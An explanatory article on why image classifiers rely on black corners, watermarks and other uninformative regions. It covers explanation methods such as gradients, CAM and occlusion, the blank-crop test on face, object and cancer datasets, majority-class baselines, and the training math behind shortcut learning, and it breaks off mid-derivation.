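# Why image networks focus on black or empty regions, and what explanation methods reveal about the dataset

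## What does it mean for a network to focus on an empty part of an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "melanoma" and "not melanoma". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from many numerical parameters set during training. Since nobody writes the decision rule by hand, researchers use explanation methods to estimate which parts of a picture influenced a prediction. Ideally, these parts contain task-relevant features, which are visible properties that define or indicate the class for the classifier's purpose, such as the irregular edge of a mole. Sometimes the methods instead mark an uninformative region, where a person sees nothing that bears on the task, such as a black border or plain background. A network shows spurious focus when its prediction relies on such a region or on another feature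 unrelated to the task.

Skin-cancer screening is a well-documented example. Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier whose round lens often leaves the corners of the photograph black. In *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, Pewton and Yap (2022) trained 18 kinds of network on 9,810 dermatoscope photographs, half of them of melanomas. The best network classified 82% of the validation images correctly. For one image, a heatmap of the network's response was brightest on the black border instead of the lesion. The network misclassified that image, so the heatmap alone might only illustrate a failure. Pewton and Yap found stronger evidence by pasting black corners of increasing size onto a photograph of a harmless lesion that the network had classified correctly. The prediction stayed correct with small corners but changed to melanoma with medium and large ones,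 and the bright area of the heatmap moved from the lesion to the edges of the picture.

### Training and test accuracy

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a grid of numbers with one or three per pixel, and outputs a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The scores are usually scaled to sum to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The networks in the skin-lesion work are convolutional, which means they pass small filters across the image in successive layers, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Developers train such a network on labeled pictures, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the score of the correct label. Each label applies to the whole picture, and the ordinary procedure doesn't mark which pixels belong to the lesion and which to the frame.

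Developers normally hold back a random part of the dataset as a test set. High accuracy on it is evidence that the network has not merely memorised its training pictures, but it doesn't show which rule the network uses, because a random split gives both parts the same regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network did very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the positions varied. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have separated the two classes on the original test set. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the dataset because of an artefact or coincidence and fails when that is absent.

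The skin-lesion collection had the same weakness. Dark corners appeared in 1,657 images of melanomas and 451 of other lesions in the training set, and in 405 and 118 in the validation set, so using the corners to predict melanoma would help on both sets. When Pewton and Yap replaced the corners with synthetic skin, the accuracy of their best type of network fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 or 0.80, depending on the filling method. On the example image, the bright area of the heatmap moved to the lesion.

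### How explanation methods score a region

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to the prediction and shows the scores as colours. Different methods compute different quantities, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

The input gradient measures sensitivity: how much would the class score change if this pixel became slightly brighter or darker? Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the usual formula for a colour image, which takes the largest value over the three colour channels $k$:

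$$R_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

One backward pass through the network yields this value for every pixel. The score's sensitivity to a pixel is different from the pixel's contribution to the score. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that uses a weighted sum of pixels, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a black rectangle would produce the same map.

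Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, which is black if the image has not been rescaled further. For the weighted sum, the product is $w_i x_i$, exactly what the pixel adds to the score. A pixel whose value is zero has a product of zero, however sensitive the network is to it.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid. The method adds up the filter maps $A_k$ of that layer, each multiplied by the weight $w_k^c$ that connects filter $k$ to class $c$:

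$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_k(i,j)$$

The result shows which broad areas hold the late-layer features that raise the score for the class. CAM needs a particular kind of final layer, but Grad-CAM, the method behind the skin-lesion heatmaps, avoids that requirement by taking the weights from gradients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used CAM on a network they had trained to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Their images were 224 by 224 pixels and the grid was 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a step of 32 pixels. In a sample of 100 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed especially strongly. Some of them were not empty, because technicians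 place a metal token there to mark left or right, but so many cells identified the source that the token cannot have been the only clue.

Occlusion tests a region directly by covering it with a fill value (also called a baseline), often black or grey, then running the network again and recording the change in the score. For Google PAIR's 2022 web article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, Bertrand, Pearce and Thain trained a classifier on cats and dogs after adding a watermark to the corner of every cat picture. Covering that corner of a cat picture changed the prediction to "dog". The method is slow because each covered box requires a new run, and it missed the watermark when the boxes were too small to hide enough of it. Fong and Vedaldi address the problem with small boxes by searching for the smallest area that sharply lowers the score when blurred. For a picture classified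 as "chocolate sauce", that area was a spoon, not the jar of sauce. They suspect that the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars.

A counterfactual image is an image changed just enough to change the network's prediction, whether by adding something or removing it. The pasted corners in the melanoma experiment are a rough, hand-made example, since of the three sizes, medium was the smallest that changed the prediction. Researchers at the University of Washington examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the heatmaps emphasised left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm in addition to the lungs or instead of them. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team also altered the X-rays, both with software and by hand. Such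 edits need to stay realistic. Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search for edits tends to produce odd, sharp patterns that lower the score without revealing anything about the network's normal behaviour.

### Three senses of "focus"

Saying that a network focuses on an empty corner of an image can mean that its prediction depends on the corner, so that changing the corner changes the output. It can also mean that an explanation method highlights the corner or, for a vision transformer, that the corner receives large attention weights. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. At every layer, each patch draws information from the others in proportion to its attention weights, which sum to one. These weights describe how information moves within one layer. Later layers may discard that information, and a large weight on plain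 background can reflect the network's internal bookkeeping more than any evidence about the class.

A network can depend on a feature even when its heatmaps show nothing unusual. The Google PAIR team trained another version of their classifier with watermarks on only half of the cat pictures. It misclassified many cats without a watermark as dogs, apparently because the watermark was missing, yet very few of the maps for those pictures highlighted the corner. The team acknowledges that poor training could explain some of these errors. Another of their networks relied on the animal's colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, which looked right, but a heatmap shows only location and cannot separate colour from shape. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a related result for computer-generated shapes. When an image lacked the misleading feature and came from an unaffected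 class, a person could not spot the faulty network from the heatmaps. A second classifier trained on such heatmaps could still identify the network with very high certainty.

Conversely, Fong and Vedaldi show gradient maps with strong responses where no obvious information is visible. In another of their examples, a different heatmap method highlighted the back bumper of a truck. When they obscured the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper was therefore lowering the score, although a viewer of the heatmap would assume it was raising it.

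### Uninformative to a person, informative about the label

A region that looks uninformative to a person can still be statistically related to the label. A region $R$ is unrelated to the label $Y$ only if knowing its pixels leaves the probability of each label unchanged, $P(Y \mid x_R) = P(Y)$. Black corners in the skin-lesion collection fail this condition. Of the 2,631 images that have them, 2,062 (78%) are melanomas, compared with about 40% of the remaining images. Someone who never looked at a lesion and answered "melanoma" whenever the corners were dark and "not melanoma" otherwise would be right on about 65% of the collection, against 50% for guessing.

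The association may not be purely accidental. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, note that when a lesion is large, the dermatologist may be unable to zoom in far enough to exclude the dark rim without cutting off part of the lesion. The dark corner could therefore indicate something about the lesion's size, but it would still be a poor basis for a diagnosis because camera settings and cropping affect it too. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks also use fine-grained patterns, almost invisible to the human eye, as shortcuts.

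Label noise, meaning wrong labels, is one of three kinds of dataset error that matter here. Random errors affect pictures with and without dark corners alike, so they are more likely to weaken an association than to create one. Errors that depend on where a picture came from are more harmful. In the X-ray study, software derived the labels for Mount Sinai Hospital from radiologists' reports and counted a scan as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Labelling for the other hospitals was stricter, so a scan's label depended partly on which hospital it came from.

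A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected, processed or stored the images, not from what the images show. Examples include the dark corners and the copyright notice at the bottom of certain horse pictures, which a classifier in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) relied on almost exclusively. Storage can also cause artefacts. Mount Sinai kept its emergency-department X-rays in an inverted colour scheme, which Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images by hand. The selection of images can produce a similar association without any artefact. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose 20 pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As they had intended, the classifier then predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom.

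The third kind of error arises when classes come from different sources, because any trace of the source can then help the network predict the class. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH. To measure the effect of this imbalance, Zech and colleagues built training sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospital systems. They report AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With equal rates, the network reached 0.739 on new images from the same two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it did better on new images from those sources, at 0.899, but worse on the Indiana images, at 0.641.

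### Data, network or explanation method

A bright patch on an empty region may have any of three causes. The region may be correlated with the label in the data. The network may respond to the region because of its architecture, or because of how it extends a learned rule to unfamiliar images. The explanation method may also create the patch, even when the network's output depends little or not at all on the region. These causes can combine. For example, a fully connected network trained on drawings of stars and moons learned a rule based on position, but Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented that shortcut on the same drawings.

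In a follow-up study, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues trained a network only on skin images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. On the images with large corners, it classified nearly every lesion as melanoma, and its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it classified correctly, was 0.01. The example heatmap for a large corner lay almost entirely on the dark area. The network could not have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma from its training images, because none of them had dark corners. But the dark area did affect its predictions, since filling the corners with synthetic skin raised specificity to as much as 0.50. The network most likely treated an unfamiliar dark area as it would a dark lesion, and Pewton and colleagues point out that a common form of melanoma is dark brown or black. They then trained another network on images with realistic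 artificial corners. Its specificity on the large-corner images was 0.80, but its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detected, was 0.39, compared with 0.99 for the original network.

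## Can a region that looks blank predict the label?

Black corners on a skin photograph are easy to see once pointed out, but a background can also predict the label when it looks the same in every class. Lior Shamir, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, has studied this possibility with various co-authors since 2008. Their main tool is the blank-crop test, which trains and tests a classifier only on small pieces of background to see whether they predict the label. Some results are hard to explain without a dataset artefact, but others, including several figures from a large 2026 study of cancer images, are exactly what a classifier would score by giving the same answer every time.

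### How plain pixels come to differ between classes

A digital camera rarely records pure black. Heat in the sensor frees electrons, which the camera counts as light, so a warm sensor gives a slightly brighter and grainier black than a cold one. Stray light and the camera's electronics shift the value further. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a person cannot tell a dark background that averages 12.0 from one that averages 12.5. A program can, because it can average many pixels. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ pixels has a standard error of

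$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the noise in a 20 by 20 pixel patch ($n = 400$) has a standard deviation of two brightness levels, the standard error of the mean is 0.1 levels, so a difference of half a level is five standard errors. A classifier can also detect how grainy the background is or how similar neighbouring pixels are.

Differences of this kind help only if they coincide with the label. Suppose that the background $x_R$ is related to the label $Y$ only through the session $s$ in which somebody took the picture. Then

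$$P(Y \mid x_R) = \sum_s P(Y \mid s)\, P(s \mid x_R)$$

If every session contains the same mix of classes, $P(Y \mid s)$ equals $P(Y)$, so the background doesn't help predict the label even if it clearly identifies the session. But if a photographer takes all the pictures of one object before starting the next, identifying the session also identifies the object. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, think this is probably why some datasets are so easy to classify from tiny pieces of the images. They list slight changes in lighting, sensor temperature, and how photographers hold or focus the camera as possible differences between sessions. For medical images, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, add the position of the scanner or patient and the technician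 who takes the image.

Processing can have the same effect. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each, so strong compression produces a flatter background with faint steps at the block edges. Shrinking a large photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the grain, while a photograph that was already small keeps more of it. Padding extends a picture to a standard shape, usually with pixels of exactly 0, which differ from a camera's black by a few levels. The width of the padding also reveals the shape of the original picture.

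Okonoda and colleagues argue that processing cannot explain their results, because they treated all images alike. This rules out their own cropping and resizing, but hospitals and dataset compilers may have already processed images of different classes with different software.

### The blank-crop test step by step

The procedure is simple enough to run on almost any dataset with a plain background:

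1. Choose a position that shows only background in every image, such as the top left corner, and cut out a small square there. The usual size is 20 by 20 pixels.
2. Give each piece the label of the picture it came from. The new dataset has the same classes and the same number of images as the old one.
3. Look at the pieces. If they include part of the object, or if a person can tell the classes apart, a high score is no evidence of a hidden artefact.
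4. Divide the pieces into a training set and a test set, and train a classifier with the settings used for the full pictures. A network with a fixed input size needs enlarged pieces, typically 224 by 224 pixels.
5. Compare the accuracy on the test pieces with the accuracy that a classifier could reach without looking at them.

Mistakes are easiest to make in the comparison. With $K$ classes of equal size, every blind strategy scores $1/K$ on average. With unequal classes, a classifier does better by always answering with the most common class. The accuracy it reaches that way is the majority-class rate:

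$$\frac{\max_k n_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test images in class $k$. If 80 of 100 test images show healthy tissue, the majority-class rate is 80%. A score of 78% from blank pieces would then be no evidence of anything, although it is far above the 50% that people often call chance for two classes.

If a classifier trained only on the background scores clearly above the majority-class rate, the background contains information about the label. This does not show that a network trained on the full images uses that information, because the classifier in the test had nothing else to learn from. The same limit applies to tests that black out the lungs or the lesion and keep the rest of the image, and to tests that keep only a few scattered pixels.

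### Faces, objects and endoscopy images

The first of these studies concerned face recognition, where each class is a person. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, cut a piece without face or hair from every picture in several well-known datasets. His classifier, which was not a neural network, computed 2,633 numerical descriptions of each piece, such as its texture, edges and brightness, and weighted them by how well they separated the people in the training set. It then gave each new piece the label of the most similar training pieces. Shamir trained it on 80% of each person's images (four of five in the FERET dataset) and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Within each dataset every person had the same number of images, so the majority-class rate is one divided by the number of people.

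| Dataset | People | What the piece shows | Majority-class rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 10 | Blank background | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | Blank background | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | Blank background | 2.6% | 58% |
| Yale B | 10 | Objects behind the person, the same for everyone | 10% | 99% |
| Color FERET | 994 | Background, visibly different for some people | 0.1% | 13.5% |
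| ORL | 40 | Usually some clothing | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| Essex | 100 | Background that differs between people on purpose | 1% | 97% |

The figures for ORL and Essex are unsurprising because clothes and deliberately varied backgrounds visibly differ between people. The JAFFE result is much more striking because its pieces, 25 by 200 pixels from the top left, showed only blank background, yet the classifier identified the person in 94% of them. The pieces from the Indian Face Dataset also looked blank. In FERET, the backgrounds of some of the first ten people looked very similar, but others differed noticeably, so visible differences probably contributed to its 13.5%.

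Shamir proposed a correction for studies that use such datasets. If a method recognises a share $C$ of the faces, and a classifier recognises a share $B$ of the people from blank background, the corrected accuracy for $N$ people is

$$P = C - \left(B - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

For JAFFE, $B$ is 0.94 and $N$ is 10, so even a method that recognised every face would get a corrected score of 0.16. This estimate is too low because an image may be recognisable from both the face and the background, and the formula counts all such images as recognised from the background. The corrected score is better treated as a pessimistic limit on how much face recognition can be inferred from the original score.

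Model and Shamir extended the test to nine datasets of objects and scenes, using a similar classifier, 20 random splits per dataset, and again equal numbers of test images per class. On the 100 objects in COIL-100, the classifier reached 70.6% accuracy from pieces of 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 1% by chance. On the 20 objects in COIL-20, it reached 81.1%, compared with 5% by chance. The gap between accuracy and chance was much smaller for datasets compiled from many sources. It was smallest for PASCAL, where accuracy was 7.6% and chance was 5.3%.

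The COIL figures are less remarkable than they look, because Model and Shamir took these pieces from the centre of the image. Each COIL image shows a single object on a turntable with the background removed, so a central piece shows part of the object's surface. A person cannot identify a cup from such a small patch, but a pale cup and a dark toy still differ in brightness there. That brightness is a property of the object, not necessarily an artefact of the photography.

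For NEC Animals, a dataset of 60 objects in front of a standard background, Model and Shamir also cut pieces from the bottom right corner, where no part of the object was visible. The pieces looked alike, but the classifier still classified 33.7% of them correctly, compared with 1.7% for guessing. With pieces of 200 by 200 pixels, accuracy rose to 45.5%. This avoids the problem with the COIL pieces.

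They also tested whether small pieces contain something generally true of an object. They trained the classifier to separate cars from animals on pieces from one dataset and tested it on pieces from another. Accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 72.6% within a single dataset, but from 48.4% to 52.1% across the twelve combinations of different datasets, which is no better than guessing. The classifier had learned something specific to the dataset. Because the four datasets were collections of varied photographs, the experiment does not show how much of the COIL result comes from the objects themselves.

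Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy*, repeated the test with convolutional networks, mainly on medical images, and found that the networks could reach high accuracy on parts of the images without medical content. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, give some of the figures. On Yale Faces B, a network identified the person from a 20 by 20 pixel corner with about 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.57% (one in 28) by chance. On Kvasir, which has eight classes of endoscopy images of the digestive tract, accuracy from corner pieces was about 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

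The Kvasir classes are equal in size, so 12.5% is also the majority-class rate. The effect is smaller than for the faces, but the task is closer to medical practice. The corner may predict the label because doctors examine the stomach and the bowel with different endoscopes, which may frame the picture differently. It would then help distinguish the upper from the lower digestive tract without revealing anything about disease. The accuracy alone cannot confirm this explanation.

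### Images without a blank area

Many pictures have no part that can safely be assumed irrelevant to the label. A street photograph or a microscope slide may have useful detail right up to the edge, and even a patch of sky can reasonably suggest an aeroplane. In the master's thesis *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, supervised by Shamir, Erukude (2024) looks for ways to test the whole picture instead. The experiments use VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, on six datasets. Two contain varied photographs (Imagenette and Natural Images), and three come from controlled settings (COIL-20, Yale Faces and a set of lung CT scans). The sixth, Caltech 20, is a mixture.

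The thesis first applies the ordinary blank-crop test to the top left corner of each image. Accuracy was 17% on Imagenette against 10% for guessing, 44% on the CT scans against 25%, and 27.8% on COIL-20 against 5%. COIL-20 has an artificial black background, so either some of the objects reach into the corner or pixels that look black differ slightly from object to object. The 25% chance level for the CT scans assumes that the four classes are equally common. If they are not, always guessing the most common class would score higher.

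For the second test, Erukude cut each image into square tiles, shuffled them at random, and retrained the network. Single-pixel tiles remove all shapes and leave only the proportions of colours and grey levels. With these tiles, accuracy on Imagenette fell from 59% to 10%, the chance level. It was 40.5% on Natural Images, where guessing would give 14.3%, 38% on the CT scans, and 20% on COIL-20. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, accuracy was 28.4% on Imagenette, 36.3% on Natural Images, and 44% on the CT scans.

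Erukude treats scores above chance on scrambled images as a possible sign of bias, but scrambling preserves a lot of legitimate information. The aeroplanes, flowers and cats in Natural Images differ in their typical colours, and a 16-by-16-pixel tile can still show fur or petals. The test shows that a dataset can be classified without the object's shape, but it cannot distinguish an artefact from colour, texture or context.

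Erukude, Joshi and Shamir tried to make this distinction by transforming the images. A Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, lowered accuracy on all six datasets, from 59% to 38% on Imagenette and from 100% to 80% on COIL-20, so it did not separate the two kinds of dataset. A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail but keeps track of where each occurs. It lowered accuracy on both collections of varied photographs, from 59% to 50% on Imagenette and from 85% to 72.8% on Natural Images. Accuracy hardly fell on the controlled datasets. It stayed at 100% on COIL-20, went from 70% to 69% on the CT scans, and rose from 70% to 80% on Yale Faces.

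A median filter, which replaces every pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, gave a weaker version of the same pattern. Accuracy fell by about four points on Imagenette and three on Natural Images, but did not change on COIL-20 and Yale Faces. Applying the filter and then the wavelet transform gave accuracies of 49.5% on Imagenette and 70.6% on Natural Images, with no loss on the three controlled datasets. Erukude and colleagues conclude from these results that if accuracy stays level or rises after the wavelet transform or median filter, the original accuracy may depend on an artefact of how the images were taken.

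A simpler explanation for the pattern is that controlled datasets show the same objects or people in nearly the same way each time, so a network can lose some detail and still classify them. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already at its maximum, so it could not rise. The rise on Yale Faces may be small in absolute terms, because the thesis describes a test set of 90 images, on which ten percentage points is nine images. A fair test of the rule would include controlled datasets known to be free of artefacts, to see whether their accuracy drops. Without them, the results show only that the transforms affect two styles of dataset differently, and the link to artefacts depends on earlier blank-crop results for the controlled datasets.

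### The thirteen cancer datasets

The 2026 study by Okonoda and colleagues is the largest application of the blank-crop test to medicine. It covers thirteen public datasets, including breast ultrasound, lung CT, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of stained tissue. They cut five pieces of 20 by 20 pixels from every image, one from each corner and one from the centre, and trained four common convolutional networks on each set of pieces to predict whether cancer was present. They report accuracy above the 50% expected by chance on all the datasets, and as high as 93% on one, and conclude that the networks use information unrelated to the disease.

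However, 50% is the wrong comparison for most of these datasets. BreastMNIST, the ultrasound set, illustrates why. VGG16 scored 73.08% on the pieces from all four corners. The public test set contains 156 images, of which 114 show no malignant tumour, and

$$\frac{114}{156} = 0.7308$$

A network that answered "no cancer" for every image would therefore score 73.08%, the same to two decimal places. The best result from any of the four networks on the BreastMNIST pieces was 75.64%, or 118 correct answers, four more than that constant answer would get. The standard error of an accuracy near 73% on 156 images is about 3.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck.

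The same check can be made for other datasets from the study, using their published class sizes.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the pieces | Most common class | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 73.08% (VGG16, corners) | 114 of 156 | 73.08% |
| ISIC-2016, skin | 80.21% (VGG16, all positions) | 304 of 379 | 80.21% |
| ISIC-2017, skin | 80.5% (VGG16, all positions) | 483 of 600 | 80.5% |
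| BreakHis 40×, breast tissue | 71.7% to 72.7% (VGG16, all positions) | 1,370 of 1,995 | 68.7% |
| IDC, breast tissue | About 85% or more (all networks) | 198,738 of 277,524 | 71.6% |

For the ISIC-2017 skin images, Okonoda and colleagues point out that VGG16 did slightly better on the pieces than on the full photographs, where it scored 79.83%. Out of 600 test images, it got 483 right on the pieces and 479 on the full photographs. Giving the same answer for every image would also get 483 right, four more than the network trained on full photographs. This points to a problem with the training or with accuracy as a measure, but it is not evidence that the corners help with the diagnosis.

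The highest score in the study comes from DermaMNIST, another set of skin images, where all four networks scored 93.42% on all four sets of corner pieces. Sixteen separately trained models would be very unlikely to get the same score by relying on faint noise, but they would if each always predicted the more common label.

On BreakHis, a set of stained breast tissue images, cancer is the more common class, so a network that gave every image the same answer would answer "cancer". Recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of "cancer" answers that are correct) help to recognise such a network. Its recall would be 100%, and its precision would equal the share of cancer images in the test set. At a magnification of 40, VGG16 called nearly all the pieces cancer, with a recall of 99.7% to 99.8% and a precision of 71.0% to 71.8%.

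These numbers imply that VGG16 correctly labeled only about one in ten of the benign images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that share and the recall, is about 55%. Giving every image the same answer would score 50%, whatever the class sizes, so the network had learned a little from the pieces, but far less than its accuracy of 72% suggests. ResNet50, another of the four networks, had an accuracy of only 55% to 58% on the pieces, below the majority-class rate, but its precision was about 77%. Since fewer than 70% of the images show cancer, its "cancer" answers probably contained some information despite its low accuracy.

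### The runs with equal classes

Okonoda and colleagues repeated the experiment on several datasets with equal numbers of images per class. This is the right remedy and would settle the question if the test images were also divided equally among the classes, but at least some of the results show that they were not.

For PathMNIST, a set of images of stained bowel tissue, the balanced classes had 9,366 images each. The preprint's column headings for these results are out of order, but the values can be matched to the right measures because two of them determine a third. On the corner pieces, InceptionV3 had an accuracy of 81.36%, a precision of 81.36% and a recall of 100%. A network would get these scores by giving the same answer for every image if 81.36% of the test images belonged to that class. With balanced classes its accuracy would have been 50%, so most likely only the training set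 was balanced. The best accuracy any network reached on the pieces in this run was 82.91%, about one and a half points higher than giving the same answer every time, compared with more than 97% on the full images.

The run on ISIC-2018 has a similar flaw. Accuracy on the pieces was around 63%, but recall was only 2% to 8%, so the networks almost always predicted "no cancer". If the test set had equal numbers of cancers and harmless lesions, accuracy would be the average of recall and specificity. With a recall of 8%, it could not exceed 54%, even if the network classified every harmless lesion correctly. The reported 63% is possible only if harmless lesions outnumbered cancers in the test set.

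The preprint also reports the same figures for BreastMNIST, with some of the rows in a different order. There, the networks score about 85% on the bottom left corner and 62% on the full image, which makes little sense. The figures fit ISIC-2018 better, where the full image gets the 85%. If they do belong to ISIC-2018, the equal-class results for BreastMNIST are missing. Either set is worth checking against the version in the journal *Electronics* before citing it.

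Two other runs look stronger. Most networks reached 70% to 80% on the pieces when trained with 405 BreakHis images per class, and many results were above 90% with 458 DermaMNIST images per class. These effects would be substantial if the classes in the test sets were also equal in size. If the classes were equal only in the training sets, as appears to be the case for PathMNIST, the figures are again close to what a network would score by always giving the same answer.

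On ISIC-2019, the networks mostly failed to predict the label from pieces of the images. In the run with equal classes, they scored 61% to 68% on full images and mostly between 41% and 57% on the pieces. The one higher score, 64% for VGG16 on pieces from the centre, had a recall of only 5%. Okonoda and colleagues describe these results as roughly chance level.

### Pieces that are not empty

The IDC dataset passes the majority-class check, since all four networks reached about 85% or more on the pieces and a constant answer would score 71.6%. But IDC consists of small tiles of stained breast tissue, each about 50 by 50 pixels. A piece of 20 by 20 pixels covers 16% of a tile and usually shows tissue. Tumours change how densely cells are packed and how strongly they take up the stain, so the colour of a small piece can be a task-relevant feature even if no pathologist would diagnose from it.

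The same objection applies to PathMNIST and BreakHis. In the original PathMNIST run, where the classes were not balanced, InceptionV3 reached 90.07% on pieces from the centre, which may well reflect a real signal rather than an artefact. The BreakHis result could also come from how the images were split. The dataset's 7,909 images come from only 82 patients, and Okonoda and colleagues describe an ordinary split into training, validation and test images. Unless they kept each patient's images together, the network could use the shade of stain to match a test image to the same patient's training images and predict their diagnosis. That would be a shortcut, but it wouldn't depend on an empty region.

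Corner pieces from skin photographs often show skin, whose colour and sun damage may be related to a person's risk of cancer. In NoduleMNIST, the lung CT set, the images are centred on the nodule, so the central piece may contain part of it, as Okonoda and colleagues acknowledge. VGG16 scored 85.81% on these central pieces and 84.84% on the full images. They still count this result as evidence that the network can identify cancer without medical information.

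Few results in these studies combine a score well above the majority-class rate with pieces that contain no part of the object. The clearest cases are JAFFE, the Indian Face Dataset and the corner pieces from NEC Animals. Kvasir also qualifies, with a smaller effect. Yale B comes close, since its pieces show recognisable objects but the same ones for every person. In these datasets, a region that looks uninformative does predict the label, by a margin that neither class sizes nor visible content can explain. None of the experiments isolates the physical cause. That would require photographing the same objects again while changing one condition at a time, such as the lighting or the sensor temperature. Okonoda and colleagues plan to collect their own images and record such conditions.

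## Why does training make a network use such a region?

Ordinary training rewards a network for matching the recorded labels, whichever pixels it uses. A network trained on full pictures could use only the object, but training does not favour this when the background also predicts the label. A network can also learn to depend on background that has no general relation to the label, either because it memorises a single picture or because the background helps it correct for noise elsewhere in the image.

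### When an object and a corner disagree

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the recorded label.

Suppose that a dataset has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and that each picture contains two clues with values of $+1$ or $-1$. An object feature $a$ agrees with the label in 90% of pictures and a corner pixel $c$ in 95%, and their errors are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible log-odds:

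$$\ln \frac{P(y=+1 \mid a, c)}{P(y=-1 \mid a, c)} = a \ln \frac{0.90}{0.10} + c \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,a + 2.94\,c$$

The two clues point to different answers in 14% of pictures, and the network follows the corner in all of these because the corner has the larger weight. The network is therefore right exactly when the corner is right, which is 95% of the time on this dataset and on any test set drawn from it. If the corner becomes random, accuracy falls to 50%. A network that used only the object would be 90% accurate whether or not the corner was random, but its average loss on the training pictures would be 0.325, higher than the 0.119 of the network that uses both clues.

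Weaker clues also receive weight. If a clue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of pictures, its ideal weight is $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero only at $p = 0.5$. A corner that agreed with the label 60% of the time would get a weight of 0.41. It could never outweigh the object in this example, but it would shift the network's confidence and could change the decision on pictures where the object was ambiguous.

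The same pressure appears in the individual training steps. For a weighted sum of clues $x_j$ with weights $w_j$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y\, x_j\, q \,\right]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label. With all weights at zero, $q$ is 0.5 everywhere, and the slopes are $-0.40$ for the object and $-0.45$ for the corner. Even if the network already had the ideal weight for the object and none for the corner, the corner's slope would be $-0.16$, so further training would still increase its weight. The pressure disappears only when the corner adds nothing to what the network can already predict.

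Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give an example with real photographs and a clue weaker than the object. They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.80, whereas networks trained on unmarked pictures reached 0.90 from the animals. Networks trained on the marked pictures scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark appeared on half of each class. Networks trained with the watermark evenly distributed reached 0.89 on those same pictures, so the drop cannot simply be due to the watermark hiding part of the animal.

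### How wrong labels strengthen an artefact

Random label noise weakens the link between the object and the recorded label, but it need not weaken the link between an artefact and that label. Take an object feature that agrees with the true class in 99% of pictures, and suppose that 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The feature now agrees with the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

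$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.892$$

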